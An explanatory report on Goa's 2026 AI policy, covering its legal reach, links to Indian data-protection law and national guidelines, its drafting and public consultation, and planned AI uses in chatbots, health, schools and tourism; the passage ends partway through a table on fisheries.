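# Goa's AI Policy 2026 and its plans for public services

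## Goa's online services and the Indian rules on AI

On 22 October 2026 the government of Goa, a small state on India's west coast, launched the Goa Artificial Intelligence Policy 2026. It is a three-year plan for using AI in public services, teaching it in schools and helping local firms adopt it. Rohan Khaunte, the state's IT minister, described the plans for public services in Hindustan Times' *Goa launches AI Policy 2026* (2026).

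The state's Department of Information Technology, Electronics and Communications (the IT department) wrote the policy and is to run it. Most of the detail here comes from the Government of Goa's *Goa Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy 2026 (Draft)* (2026), a 43-page text dated April 2026. Some of its clauses may have changed before October.

Goa's income per head is more than twice the national average and among the highest of any Indian state. Tourism and hospitality make up 16 per cent of the state's output and services as a whole 47 per cent, according to Business Standard's *Goa's AI leap* (2026). The article describes the policy, which has an outlay of about ₹250 crore (₹2.5 billion) over three years, as an attempt to diversify away from tourism. India's last completed census, in 2011, counted about 1.46 million residents in Goa. The draft policy puts tourist arrivals in 2025 at 10.8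 million, or about seven for every resident, so systems for crowds, traffic or beach safety have to work for people who do not live in the state and may speak none of its languages.

Residents can already apply for services from much of the state government through its web portal, GoaOnline. According to the draft, the portal offers more than 280 services from 41 departments and has over 9.1 lakh (910,000) registered users and 19.9 lakh (1.99 million) transactions. The IT department describes this as the digital foundation of the policy. The number of registered users equals about 62 per cent of the 2011 population, but some accounts may belong to firms or people living elsewhere. No period is given for the transaction total. At face value, it works out at about two transactions per account, which suggests that most people use the portal rarely, perhaps when they need a certificate or a licence.

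People who rarely use the portal are the most likely to want help finding the right form, so the figures give some support to the draft's plan for a chatbot there. They give less support to the draft's idea that GoaOnline's records can be used for "predictive analytics", because a department can learn very little about a person from two transactions.

### What a state policy can do

An Indian state government can issue a policy without a vote in the state's legislature, because Article 162 of the Constitution gives it executive power over the matters on which the legislature can make laws. Ministers can use that power to direct departments, set conditions for grants and decide what the state buys. A policy cannot create duties, offences and fines for everyone in the state, as an act of the legislature can, and a statute prevails over any policy that conflicts with it. The Government of Goa's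 *Maintenance of Centralized Repository of Regulatory Instruments and Periodic Regulatory Review* (2026), a notification of 24 August, lists acts, rules, government orders, circulars and policies as separate kinds of document.

The draft mostly stays within those limits. It applies to every state department, board and corporation, to state-owned companies and to local government bodies. It also covers anyone who takes a state grant, contract or concession for AI work in Goa, and private bodies that opt in to get its benefits or certificates. If a vendor breaks the conditions, the state can end the contract, withhold payment or bar the vendor from later tenders, all of which a buyer can do without a new law.

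Two clauses extend the policy further, one to AI systems "deployed in Goa's critical sectors", including healthcare, education and tourism, and the other to remotely operated systems that have "substantial effects" in the state. Read literally, these would cover a private hospital's diagnostic software or a hotel chain's booking system. However, a policy cannot compel either owner to comply unless the owner has taken state money or applied for a state certificate, so a narrower reading is more plausible. The draft's wording elsewhere supports that reading, since it requires only "Government departments and State entities" to sort AI systems into risk tiers, which run from prohibited to low-risk.

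A subsidy that a policy offers to firms can sometimes bind the state that offered it. In *Motilal Padampat Sugar Mills v. State of Uttar Pradesh*, a judgment of the late 1970s, India's Supreme Court held a state government to a tax exemption it had promised a company, because the company had relied on the promise when it built its factory. Under Goa's draft, however, every grant and incentive depends on financial approval, and separate orders from the Finance Department govern the money. Until such an order exists, a start-up counting on the draft's subsidised office space would have a weak case in court. The policy's three-year term runs from the date of its official notification, not from the launch event.

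### Which powers belong to Delhi and which to Goa

The Constitution sorts subjects into three lists, one for Parliament, one for the states and one that they share. AI is on none of them, and subjects outside the lists fall to Parliament. In practice, power over an AI system depends on how it is used. The central government is responsible for online platforms and data protection, and Parliament has already passed a law on data protection. Police, public health, hospitals, local government, agriculture and fisheries belong to the states. Education is a shared subject, although Goa runs its own government schools and chooses their software. Goa also decides what its departments buy.

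Responsibility for deepfakes, meaning AI-made video, audio or images that misrepresent a real person, is split between the central government and the state. In February 2026 the central government amended its rules for online platforms. Platforms must now remove AI-generated content within three hours of a flag from a court or a competent authority, as The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reports. Goa could not have made this rule itself, and in the draft its IT department accepts that direct regulation of private platforms "is a Central Government competence". The department plans to issue advisories and takedown requests instead. Goa's police can still investigate whoever made a deepfake, because state police enforce central criminal law.

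The state has much more control over its own institutions. If a public hospital wants software that decides which patients a doctor sees first, or a department wants to score applicants for a subsidy, Goa's government can set the terms or refuse outright without the central government's approval. These are also the uses in which a faulty system could do residents the most harm, so the policy's narrow legal reach is less of a limitation than one might expect.

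### The data protection law and its dates

Goa's departments must follow central law on personal data, whatever the state buys. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (DPDP Act) covers digital personal data and binds state governments as well as companies. The draft calls the Act and its 2025 rules the "binding legal floor" for state bodies and their vendors.

Under the Act, an organisation needs either a person's consent or one of a short list of other grounds before it processes that person's data. One ground, important to a portal like GoaOnline, allows a state to process data to provide a subsidy, benefit, service, certificate, licence or permit if the person has previously consented to such processing, or if the data are already in a government database that the central government has notified for the purpose. The rules set standards for this processing, including limits on how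 much data the state may use and how long it may keep them. The central government can also exempt named state bodies for reasons such as security and public order, which could matter for police systems.

Most of this has yet to take effect. Digital India, the central government's digital programme, announced the rules on 14 November 2025, to be phased in over eighteen months. The provisions on the Data Protection Board, the regulator, came first. Since 13 November 2026, companies have been able to apply to the Board for registration as consent managers, services that let a person give, review and withdraw consent in one place. *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026) reports that consent notices, breach reporting and penalties start on 13 May 2027, and that the government had announced no appointments to the Board as of 12 November. *DPDP Dilemma*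 (Verma, 2026) asks whether the Board is ready.

For now, the law sets few minimum requirements. The draft's timetable places the GoaOnline chatbot in a phase that ends in March 2027. If the IT department kept to that date, the chatbot would open to the public at least six weeks before the Act's main duties applied to it.

The draft partly fills the gap with its own instructions. Every public-facing AI service must have notices and consent management that comply with the Act, and departments must have procedures for reporting a data breach within 72 hours, the same period that the central rules will impose. Because these are orders to departments, they could apply from the day the state notifies the policy. Enforcement is the weak point, because until May 2027 the state would largely be checking its own compliance.

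### The IndiaAI Mission and the national guidelines

Goa also depends on the central government for equipment and training. The central cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, in March 2024 with about ₹10,372 crore over five years, some forty times what Goa has set aside. By February 2026 the mission had gathered more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, into a subsidised national pool, and was aiming for 100,000. These figures come from *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an explainer by the Press Information Bureau, the central government's press office. The mission's data library, AIKosh, held more than 9,500 datasets and 273 models for particular sectors. Training schemes, including the mission's, were supporting 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates.

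Under the draft, Goa would nominate 50 undergraduates and 50 postgraduates a year for the mission's training scheme, contribute state datasets to the national library, and get computing power through partnerships instead of buying its own machines. This is a reasonable way for a state of Goa's size to save money, but it makes part of the plan depend on training places and computing time that the central government allocates.

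The India AI Governance Guidelines are the closest India has to a national statement on how to govern AI. Goa's draft wrongly dates them to February 2026. The central Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology unveiled them on 5 November 2025 (Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025)). The error probably comes from the Press Information Bureau's later explainer, dated 15 February 2026, which describes the guidelines as "releasing in AI Impact Summit 2026", a conference in New Delhi that month. The release and the explainer both describe seven principles and six areas of recommendations, so only the date seems to be wrong.

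A committee under Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, an engineering institute, drafted the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The guidelines have seven principles: trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandability by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. The third is the most consequential. Other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint", in the words of the Press Information Bureau explainer. The guidelines describe a "techno-legal framework supported by voluntary measures". AZB & Partners (2025), a law firm, noted that they call for focused amendments to existing laws and propose no standalone AI statute. Goa's draft also promises a Responsible AI Code based on a different set of seven principles, from NITI Aayog, the central government's policy think-tank.

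Goa's draft policy states that it aligns with these national rules, which is a reasonable claim about its principles, but its methods are stricter. The national guidelines encourage voluntary safeguards in most areas, while the draft requires state bodies to complete an AI Impact Assessment, a written study of risks and remedies, before they use a high-risk system. The draft also set out its own risk tiers when the national scheme for classifying AI risks was still only a recommendation. If the national government later adopts different tiers, Goa's departments may have to reclassify their systems.

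That has become more likely, because the central government has changed its mind about legislation. At the guidelines' unveiling in November 2025, S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said the ministry's focus remained on "using existing legislation wherever possible", and the guidelines' action plan left new laws for the long term. Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that in April 2026 a new central body, the AI Governance and Economic Group, was preparing to argue for a single legal framework for AI companies. By July, according to The Pioneer, Krishnan was telling reporters that the time had probably come for separate legislation.

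Ashwini Vaishnaw, the central IT minister, then promised a consultation paper within a month. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) reported the promise on 8 October and listed AI safety, deepfakes and harm to users among the paper's subjects. On 23 October, the day after Goa's launch, Vaishnaw said the risks of AI had crossed a threshold that called for a law, and that the paper would follow in the "coming weeks" (Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026)). The paper had still not appeared by 6 December, when the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026)).

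An act of Parliament on AI could bind the private hospitals and hotel chains that Goa's policy cannot reach, and it would override the policy wherever the two conflicted. The draft policy has no clause covering such an act. It provides for replacement only by a later Goa policy and schedules the first formal review for 2028.

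## How the policy was drafted, July 2025 to May 2026

### The Goa AI Mission 2027

The policy began as one item in a wider programme, the Goa AI Mission 2027, which the state government announced in 2025 and based on the central IndiaAI Mission. Kabir Shirgaonkar, the director of the IT department, described the programme that July in Editorji's *From beaches to bots*. The state would set up GPUs to provide computing capacity, the programme's main focus. It would also prepare datasets from its own records, bring AI into schools and colleges, open AI labs and develop a language model for Konkani. Shirgaonkar grouped the work under four headings: skilling, startups and companies, capital, and government and infrastructure.

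The April 2026 draft keeps most of these items but changes their order of importance, and computing capacity now comes last. The state would have about 100 GPUs, through partnerships, in a phase running from April 2028 to March 2029, after the mission's own target year. The "AI Coach", which Shirgaonkar mentioned as a concept, has become a network of 100 industry experts. Oddly, the draft would recruit them from a pool of 500 teachers trained in AI.

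Shirgaonkar also said that an AI Advisory Council with members from several fields would come before the policy. He said the state had already formed the council, but the draft still lists establishing one among its objectives, so the 2025 council was probably informal.

On 23 August 2025 the department held a workshop on AI for governance with the Goa Institute of Management, a business school, and the IndiaAI Mission. The Government of Goa's *Goa AI Mission 2027 Sets Roadmap for Citizen-First Digital Transformation* (2025) lists speakers from UNESCO, the World Bank Group's investment arm, Google Cloud and Sarvam AI, an Indian developer of language models. Heads of the state's departments attended, and at the event the IT department signed its agreement with BHASHINI, the central government's translation programme. Some sessions covered how to assess an organisation's readiness for AI. By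 March 2026 the IT department was working on an index to score every state department's readiness, an idea that may have come from the workshop.

### The first draft and the 100-day promise

The IT department seems to have opened a file on the policy in 2025, since the reference number on its later public notice contains that year. By early March 2026 it had sent a first draft to selected organisations. Khaunte then chaired a consultation with officials, industry bodies and academics, which The Goan's *Goa begins consultations to frame State AI policy* (2026) reported on 6 March. Representatives of Sarvam AI and the IndiaAI Mission spoke about developing AI within India. Participants discussed which public services could use AI and asked for support for research, startups and training.

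A week later, on 13 March, Aleixo Reginaldo Lourenco, an independent member of Goa's Legislative Assembly, moved a resolution calling for a state policy on AI and "deep tech". It was a private member's resolution, meaning that its mover was not a minister, and it could recommend action to the government but not compel it. The text is in the Goa Legislative Assembly's *Comprehensive Goa State Artificial Intelligence and Deep-Tech Policy* (2026). Lourenco wanted "adequate budgetary allocation" for a semiconductor industry, AI lessons in schools, incentives for Goan startups, AI in public services and jobs for young Goans.

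Khaunte replied that the government would notify (officially publish) such a policy within the next 100 days, according to ThePrint's *Goa govt to roll out AI, deep-tech policy in 100 days* (2026). In the same debate, he told the assembly that the department already had a draft, according to The Goan's *Govt drafting AI Policy 2026; focus on AI in schools* (2026), so the promise was less bold than it sounds.

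Lourenco got part of what the resolution asked for. The April draft has compulsory AI classes from Class VI to Class XII, incentives for startups, and separate plans for healthcare, agriculture and tourism. However, "deep tech" is no longer in the title, and semiconductors appear only in a note on what the state of Karnataka is doing. The draft also leaves nearly all of the amounts under its budget headings to be settled when the policy is notified.

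### What industry asked for

By 7 April the department had received 57 suggestions and incorporated them into a revised draft, according to Goa Plus News' *Goa advances AI Mission under Rohan Khaunte as policy draft takes shape* (2026). If it incorporated all 57, the suggestions were probably easy to accept, or the department counted a suggestion as incorporated whenever the draft touched on its subject.

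The article names six bodies that sent suggestions, though there may have been more. Three are business associations: the Goa Technology Association, the Goa Chamber of Commerce and Industry, and the local branch of ASSOCHAM, a national federation. The others are the state's Education Department, the state-owned Goa Electronics Limited and IndiaAI. None of the six is a consumer group, trade union or civil liberties organisation. They mostly asked for faster adoption through partnerships, firm deadlines, better services, more training and uses of AI that suit Goa. The article's summary of their requests doesn't mention privacy or safety.

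The draft nevertheless says a good deal about both, much of which seems to come from national guidelines and other states. In an annex, the department compares Goa's plans with those of other Indian states and credits several of them. It took the idea of a responsible AI officer in each department from Telangana, and drew on Tamil Nadu's ethics rules for its Responsible AI Code. According to the annex, the department decided not to copy Andhra Pradesh's use of face recognition to take attendance in schools.

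On 7 April the department presented the revised draft to the Goa Technology Association. The Goan's *Govt tweaks AI policy ahead of 100-day deadline* (2026) reported that startups were worried about how the state would carry out the policy and saw no clear support for themselves. They wanted better infrastructure, access to funding and a defined route for getting their products into public services. Khaunte joined the meeting and asked about their difficulties, and officials said the final version would take the concerns into account.

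The draft that the Government of Goa published at the end of the month meets the last request best. Each year a government department would set a problem, startups would compete to solve it, and a successful entry would go through a funded pilot to full adoption, with faster purchasing during the process. On infrastructure, startups would get subsidised office space for three years and cheaper access to GPUs. The draft is weaker on funding. Its only seed fund is for startups led by women, and it does not give the fund's size.

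Some of the suggestions are visible in the text. The draft says that three AI research centres will open by 2028, "accelerated from 2030", so an earlier version must have had the later date. This fits the requests for firm deadlines. A passage on teacher training mentions work that the Department of Higher Education has already done and says the policy will not duplicate it, which reads like a reply to a comment from an education official. The draft also says that resources could be moved away from AI labs whose work companies do not adopt, and that "lab infrastructure alone has no value" unless businesses or government use the results. It is unusual for a government to write this about its own labs, and it probably started as a complaint from industry.

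### Fifteen days for the public

Khaunte released the draft on 29 April, 47 days after the promise in the assembly. In March he had promised a notified policy within 100 days, and a first draft was already in circulation. Goa Plus News' *Rohan Khaunte opens Goa’s Draft AI Policy for public feedback* (2026) quotes him as saying, "On March 13, we promised a framework within 100 days". By that account the department had finished early. At the same event he said the final policy would still be in place within the 100 days, as The Goan's *AI draft policy to be out on May 4* (2026) reported.

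Khaunte announced that the public would have 15 days to comment, starting on 4 May. The Government of Goa's *Public Notice* (2026), dated 30 April, set the same 15-day period but started it from the notice's publication, although the draft would not be online until 4 May. If the department published the notice on the day it was dated, comments closed on 15 May, 11 days after people could first read the draft. By Khaunte's account, they closed on about 19 May. Residents therefore had at most 15 days to read 43 pages and email a response, while the organisations on the department's list had been commenting since early March.

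The notice also summarised the draft poorly. It listed four pillars that closely follow the mission's four headings from 2025, but the draft has six, including "Responsible, Safe, and Ethical AI". Nothing in the notice indicated that the draft dealt with surveillance or automated decisions on benefits.

Under the draft, the public would get 45 to 60 days to comment on three later documents: the AI Ethics Framework, the Responsible AI Code and the schedule that sorts uses of AI into risk tiers. That is three to four times as long as the department allowed for comments on the whole policy.

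The draft already settles some of the most important questions, including which uses of AI the state bans outright and which count as high-risk, and those choices will be hard to reverse by the time the longer consultations open. There is still a case for a shorter consultation on the policy, since it is mostly a statement of aims and people may have more to say once they can see the detailed rules. Since 2014, India's central government has asked its own ministries to give the public at least 30 days to comment on draft laws, twice as long as Goa allowed. That guidance does not cover a state policy, but it is a reasonable yardstick.

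More readers might also have caught some mistakes. The draft calls its programme for small firms "Udyam AI" in some places and "AI Disha" in others. It gives both 2027 and 2029 as the deadline for a guide to buying AI, and schedules an evaluation for the fourth year of a three-year policy.

On 5 May, the local newspaper The Goan published an early critique, the editorial *Goa’s draft AI policy* (2026). The editorial welcomed the plans for Konkani and public services but doubted that the state could carry them out. It called the draft's target of attracting five global AI companies to Goa by 2028 overambitious. It also asked for regular audits and clear lines of responsibility, warned that digital services could shut out people with little access or experience, and questioned whether the Advisory Council would have enough authority and independence.

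The draft partly meets the request for audits, since outside auditors would check high-risk systems every year, but the state would not appoint a panel of auditors until the phase that starts in April 2027. The editorial has a stronger point about access, because farmers would keep an offline alternative to AI advice but the plans for GoaOnline contain no similar guarantee.

The worry about the council also seems justified. Under the draft, the Chief Minister or another minister would chair it, and ministers and officials would hold about 13 of its 23 seats. The council could approve budgets and issue guidelines, but the draft does not give it an explicit power to stop a department from using a system.

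### The missed deadline

The 100 days ended on 21 June. The state launched the policy on 22 October, day 223, about four months late. Counting the launch as the end of the delay is generous, because Khaunte had promised notification.

The original timetable gave the department only about five weeks after comments closed in mid-May to read them, revise the draft, get approval and publish the result. The launch actually came about five months after comments closed, so a longer consultation would not have delayed it. If the department had allowed 60 days from 4 May, comments would have closed on 3 July, 111 days before the launch.

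The delay also disrupted deadlines in the draft. The AI Impact Assessment process was due to be operating by September 2026, along with the schedule of risk tiers. The schedule first needs at least 45 days of public consultation, so the department could have met that deadline only by starting work under a policy the state had not yet launched.

### Social media for under-16s

At the draft's release, Khaunte also spoke about restricting social media for children under 16. PSU Watch's *Goa Govt unveils draft AI policy* described this as part of the policy, but none of the draft's ten sections is about children's use of social media. In January 2026, before the draft was published, Khaunte had said that officials were studying Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s and that Goa might bring in a similar one, as The Goan's *Goa weighs ban on social media for children under 16* (2026) reported.

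Online platforms are a matter for the central government, as Khaunte acknowledged on 5 March at the first meeting of a state committee on the subject. The Goan's *Govt to study social media impact on children under 16, forms panel* reported that the committee's report was to go through the Chief Minister, Pramod Sawant, to Vaishnaw, the central IT minister, and then to the Prime Minister.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. On 29 April, Khaunte told reporters that "the report is ready" and that it proposed restrictions on harmful platforms, not a ban. The same day, Goa Plus News quoted him as saying he was still waiting for comments. Outlook India's *Goa Proposes Social Media Ban For Under-16s, Submits Formal Plan To Centre* contradicts its own headline by reporting that the state "will soon submit" a plan. On 25 September, Khaunte was still planning to discuss restrictions with Vaishnaw,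 according to the Marathi newspaper Pudhari News (2026).

For a while the central government seemed open to the idea. Prime Minister Narendra Modi praised Australia's law, and in July the IT ministry was consulting on limits for under-16s but had not decided, as Prokerala's *Centre in talks with stakeholders on social media curbs for kids* (2026) reported. On 16 October the Supreme Court asked the central government to respond to a petition for age-based restrictions, according to IANS' *SC issues notice to Centre on plea seeking age-based restrictions for children* (2026). By late November the government had apparently decided against an age limit for teenagers and preferred self-regulation, according to the Malayalam newspaper Siraj Daily (2026).

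If that decision holds, Goa's proposal has little chance unless the court intervenes. Even so, the DPDP Act will give parents some control from May 2027, when platforms will generally need a parent's verifiable consent before processing the personal data of anyone under 18.

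## What the draft plans for each public service

The draft lists its uses of AI in two places, a chapter on government services and a "roadmap" for seven sectors. Together the lists contain more than thirty systems, some of which appear twice. In the preamble, the Government of Goa promises a designated officer for each major initiative, but the lists name almost no officers and set a specific deadline only for the chatbots. Tourism, health and fisheries share a looser deadline of March 2027 to have their first "sandboxes" (small supervised trials) running.

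A State AI Action Plan, due within six months of the policy's notification, would set the targets. Each department would also have to seek money for its AI projects in its own budget, on top of any money from central schemes. A system's place on the list therefore shows that the IT department wants it, but gives little indication of whether a health or fisheries official has agreed to run it.

### GoaOnline and other citizen services

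The draft provides for a chatbot on GoaOnline in Konkani, Hindi and English by 2027. A test version was already live when the draft came out. Chief Minister Sawant launched it on 17 February 2026, according to Goa Plus News' *Goa Government introduces Goa’s Digital Assistsant* (2026). Users can ask it questions, submit and track applications, and download certificates and payment receipts. The IT department built it with Goa Electronics Limited, and it draws on government databases. Khaunte expects it to reduce routine work for staff and to spread to every office, according to The Goan's *Govt launches AI-powered aide to simplify services* (2026).

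It was the third such announcement in less than a year. In March 2025 the state announced an "AI-assisted" WhatsApp service covering 241 government services (The Goan's *GoaOnline services now on WhatsApp; 241 govt services available*, 2025). That July, at the launch of the Goa AI Mission, the government promised chatbots for 240 services and for every department (The Navhind Times' *Soon, all depts to have AI-powered chatbots to address consumer queries*, 2025). A fourth announcement followed in September 2026, when Sawant inaugurated an AI chatbot on WhatsApp (Pudhari News' *CM Pramod Sawant*). It is unclear whether this chatbot replaced the March 2025 service or added to it.

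The draft's 2027 date presumably refers to a finished version that works in all three languages. Konkani will probably be the hardest, because the state was still asking residents to contribute data for its Konkani language model on 1 December, as Patnaik reported in *State launches ‘Data Daan’ drive to refine Konkani AI model* (2026). The test version accepts real applications. If people have applied through it since February 2026, it will have handled personal data for almost fifteen months before the DPDP Act's main duties apply.

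Checking an application's status or fetching a receipt only requires the chatbot to look up an existing record. A question such as "which certificate do I need for this scholarship?" is much riskier, because the chatbot can give a fluent wrong answer, and the user may find out only after the deadline has passed. The draft proposes monitoring AI services through satisfaction surveys, which will miss this kind of error if people are happy with an answer they don't know is wrong. A better check would be to test the chatbot in each language on a few hundred questions with known answers and publish the scores.

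The eastern Indian state of Odisha has a similar WhatsApp chatbot, Ama Sathi, which Mishra (2026) describes in *Ama Sathi* as a joint project of a state government centre and Meta. It works in Odia and English and accepts spoken questions, according to Informatics, a magazine of the central government's IT agency. Goa's February announcement doesn't mention speech, although accepting spoken questions would help people who read with difficulty more than a second written language would.

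For complaints, the draft provides for software that reads each one, classifies it by subject and sends it to an official in the right department. It sets no date for introducing the software. The state has been opening new ways to complain, starting with a website and mobile app (The Goan's *CM launches Public Grievances website, mobile app to boost citizen services*). In March 2026 it was also planning a round-the-clock telephone helpline, according to The Goan's *Govt to launch apps, 24x7 CM Helpline for grievances* (2026). More channels will mean more complaints to sort, and current language models are good at sorting text. Mistakes should do little harm as long as the office that receives a misdirected complaint can pass it on. However, faster routing saves a day or two at most if the main delay is in fixing the problem, such as repairing a road. The draft would measure how long complaints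 *about AI* take to resolve, but not complaints in general.

The draft's plan for right-to-information requests is a single line about cutting response times. Under the Right to Information Act 2005, officials normally have 30 days to answer a request for government records. The draft does not specify whether the software would search files, draft replies or black out personal details. Searching would save the most time, but its errors would be the hardest to detect. If the software overlooks a file, the applicant is told that no such record exists and has little reason to doubt it. The official would remain answerable, because the state's information commission can fine an officer up to ₹25,000 for an unjustified delay or refusal.

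AI would also help to check building plans. The draft does not specify the inputs, but such software normally compares digital drawings with the rules on height, floor area and distance from the boundary, then lists possible breaches for a planning official. The draft forbids any adverse administrative decision based on AI alone, which protects applicants whose plans the software wrongly faults. This rule protects neighbours less when the software misses a breach, because an approval is not adverse to the applicant. Officials under pressure to approve plans faster also have the least reason to recheck plans in which the software found no breaches.

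The same part of the draft includes software to predict when roads and bridges need repair, and camera-based traffic management at congested junctions. Goa's traffic cameras began issuing automated fines on 1 August, according to The Navhind Times' *AI traffic management system begins issuing e-challans* (2026).

### Hospitals and health centres

District hospitals would get diagnostic tools that are "assistive, not autonomous", so a doctor would make every diagnosis. The draft does not name a disease, a type of scan or a date. That makes the plan hard to judge, because showing that one program can find tuberculosis on a chest X-ray does little to show that another can spot eye disease in a photograph.

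The draft is more specific about triage. Patients at primary health centres and the smaller sub-centres below them would have telemedicine consultations, and software would help decide how urgent each case is. It would presumably use symptoms and basic measurements such as temperature and blood pressure. The dangerous mistake is to rate a seriously ill patient as routine. Doctors are less likely to catch this than the opposite mistake, because they see the patients ranked most urgent first and may not reach the others for hours. It would help if a nurse checked a random sample of the patients ranked least urgent.

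The draft proposes two uses of AI for disease outbreaks. One is a prediction model that would combine data on social conditions with reports from the Integrated Disease Surveillance Programme, the national scheme through which clinics and laboratories report infectious diseases. The other would add AI to the state's own surveillance system. Both would send warnings to health officials, who would have to decide whether to investigate.

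India's National Centre for Disease Control, which runs the national programme, already uses AI to look for outbreaks in news reports. *Health Sentinel* (2025), a paper on that system, reports that it had processed more than 300 million articles since April 2022 and identified over 95,000 separate health events. Experts at the centre shortlisted about 3,500 of these as potential outbreaks, or roughly one in 27. Goa has about a thousandth of India's population, so its share would be two or three events a month, a manageable number to review. The figures do not show how many outbreaks the system missed, and a model based on clinic reports might perform differently.

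Goa's IT department uses Rajasthan's health platform as its benchmark. That platform has reportedly reached more than 46 million people and identified 6 million of them, about 13 per cent, as high-risk. The same rate in Goa would produce a list of roughly 190,000 people, far more than health workers could visit quickly. The draft does not report how many of Rajasthan's 6 million turned out to be ill or got treatment, which Goa would need to know before copying the system.

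Managing drug stocks may be the best place to start. Software would forecast demand at Goa Medical College, the state's main public hospital, and at government pharmacies, and staff would use the forecasts to reorder. A bad forecast can still leave a patient without medicine, but staff can check the shelves. The state could measure success by counting the days a drug was out of stock, though the draft sets no target for this. The state has also announced AI-based treatment facilities for the college, according to Pudhari News' *Vishwajit Rane*.

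### Predicting which pupils will drop out

Both of the draft's lists include dropout prediction without giving a date. The software would identify pupils who may leave school early so that someone can intervene, but the draft does not specify what data it would use, who would see the results or what help a pupil would get. Such systems usually use attendance, marks and family circumstances. Goa might also be able to use daily test results, because the IT department wants to adapt a scheme from Andhra Pradesh in which pupils at about 8,000 government high schools answer short quizzes on handheld clickers.

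To illustrate how often such a system could be wrong, suppose Goa scores 10,000 pupils, of whom 200 (2 per cent) will drop out within the year. In this invented example, the software flags 80 per cent of those who will leave and clears 90 per cent of those who will stay.

1. Of the 200 pupils who will leave, it flags 160 and misses 40.
2. Of the 9,800 who will stay, it clears 8,820 and wrongly flags 980.
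3. Teachers receive a list of 1,140 names, and 980 of them, or 86 per cent, are pupils who were never going to leave.

The system is right about 8,980 of the 10,000 pupils, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 90 per cent accurate. A program that flagged nobody would be 98 per cent accurate and completely useless. The share of correct flags is a better figure to ask for. If *p* is the share of pupils who leave, *s* the share of leavers the system flags and *c* the share of stayers it clears, then

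$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

The next table varies the numbers, keeping *s* at 80 per cent.

| Invented scenario, 10,000 pupils | Leavers flagged | Leavers missed | Stayers wrongly flagged | Wrong flags as share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% leave, 90% of stayers cleared | 160 | 40 | 980 | 86% |
| 2% leave, 99% of stayers cleared | 160 | 40 | 98 | 38% |
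| 10% leave, 90% of stayers cleared | 800 | 200 | 900 | 53% |

When fewer pupils drop out, a larger share of the names on the list are mistakes. The same software could therefore work tolerably in a district where many pupils leave and badly in one where few do.

How much this matters depends on what happens to a flagged pupil. If the school offers extra tutoring or a friendly call home, 980 mistakes cost some money and do little harm. If the flag stays on a pupil's record, or teachers start to expect less of that child, the system could cause the child to drop out. The draft bans emotion recognition in schools but has no specific rule on who may see a dropout score or when the school must delete it.

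In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues examined nearly a decade of data from a system that the US state uses to predict which pupils will drop out. The system ranked pupils accurately by risk. It may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the researchers could not reliably rule out that it had no effect. They also argued that the state could direct help just as efficiently using information about pupils' schools and districts instead of individual risk scores.

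That last result suggests that Goa could start more cheaply by finding the schools that lose the most pupils and sending more counsellors there, without collecting new data on any child. Individual scores might still help if dropout risk varies more within Goa's schools than between them. The state could test this on its old records before buying anything.

For schools, the draft also plans learning software that adapts to each pupil, with material in Konkani and English, and AI coaching assistants for teachers.

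### Tourism, beaches and floods

The draft lists more plans for tourism than for any other sector. One system would predict crowds at popular beaches and heritage sites and warn the authorities and the public about overcrowding, bad weather or accidents. It would connect to the National Disaster Management Authority, a central government body. The draft does not specify what data the system would use.

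A second system would forecast demand for rooms, transport and supplies across the state, and alert tourism businesses, local bodies and the public when a place neared its "carrying capacity". The draft defines this as the most tourism a site can sustain without unacceptable damage to its environment, society or infrastructure. Deciding how much damage is acceptable requires a judgment that AI cannot make by estimating how many people are on a beach. The IT department would set the limits in consultation with the state tourism board, local bodies and the National Institute of Oceanography. Shack owners and hotels lose business if a limit is low, so agreeing on the limits will probably be harder than building the software.

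Under the draft's definitions, the automatic alerts would also "enforce" the limits. But an alert cannot physically stop visitors from driving in, and the draft gives no one a new power to close a full beach. Some visitors would go elsewhere after a public warning, perhaps to a quieter beach with fewer lifeguards.

Cameras at busy beaches would scan for swimmers in distress, rip currents, unattended luggage and public disorder, then alert lifeguards, the coastguard or the emergency services. A rip current often leaves a visible gap in the breaking waves, and a lifeguard can check an alert by looking at the water. Unattended luggage is an odd target on a beach, where nearly everyone who swims leaves a bag on the sand. If bags produce most of the alerts, lifeguards may start to ignore the system and miss an alert about a drowning swimmer. "Public disorder" is even vaguer, and scanning for it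 would mean using safety cameras for policing. The draft requires a Human Oversight Plan for all these cameras, but it would be simpler to drop the last two targets from the first trial.

Residents' opinions would go into a quarterly Community Acceptance Scorecard. Software would analyse residents' reviews, reports from local bodies and comments on feedback platforms for early signs that people are tired of tourism. The IT department and the tourism board would publish the results and could act on them. The draft would rightly measure residents' welfare alongside visitor spending, but people who post reviews are unlikely to be typical residents. A survey of a few hundred households in each coastal area would be more representative, and AI could still help to summarise the answers.

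The remaining plans are mostly for visitors. They include an assistant app in six languages, personalised recommendations, and sustainability ratings for hotels and beach shacks. The ratings would combine data on energy, water, waste and transport into a carbon footprint per visitor per day, which the state would publish annually. The Navhind Times' *Goa tourism to get AI boost* (2026) reported that the Tourism Department invited bids for an AI tourism platform in July 2026.

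The draft promises flood dashboards that monitor rivers and the coast in real time, presumably for disaster officials. It doesn't name the obvious inputs, such as rain gauges, river levels and tides, or set a target for how many hours of warning residents should get. Drones would separately monitor coastal erosion and coral reefs.

### Fisheries, farming and mining

In these sectors the draft is often clearer about the data, though none of the systems has its own date.

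| System | Data in | Output | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing advice | Not stated | Sea weather and fishing zones | Fishing crews |
| Fish identification | Images of the catch | Species and quality grade | People at landing centres |
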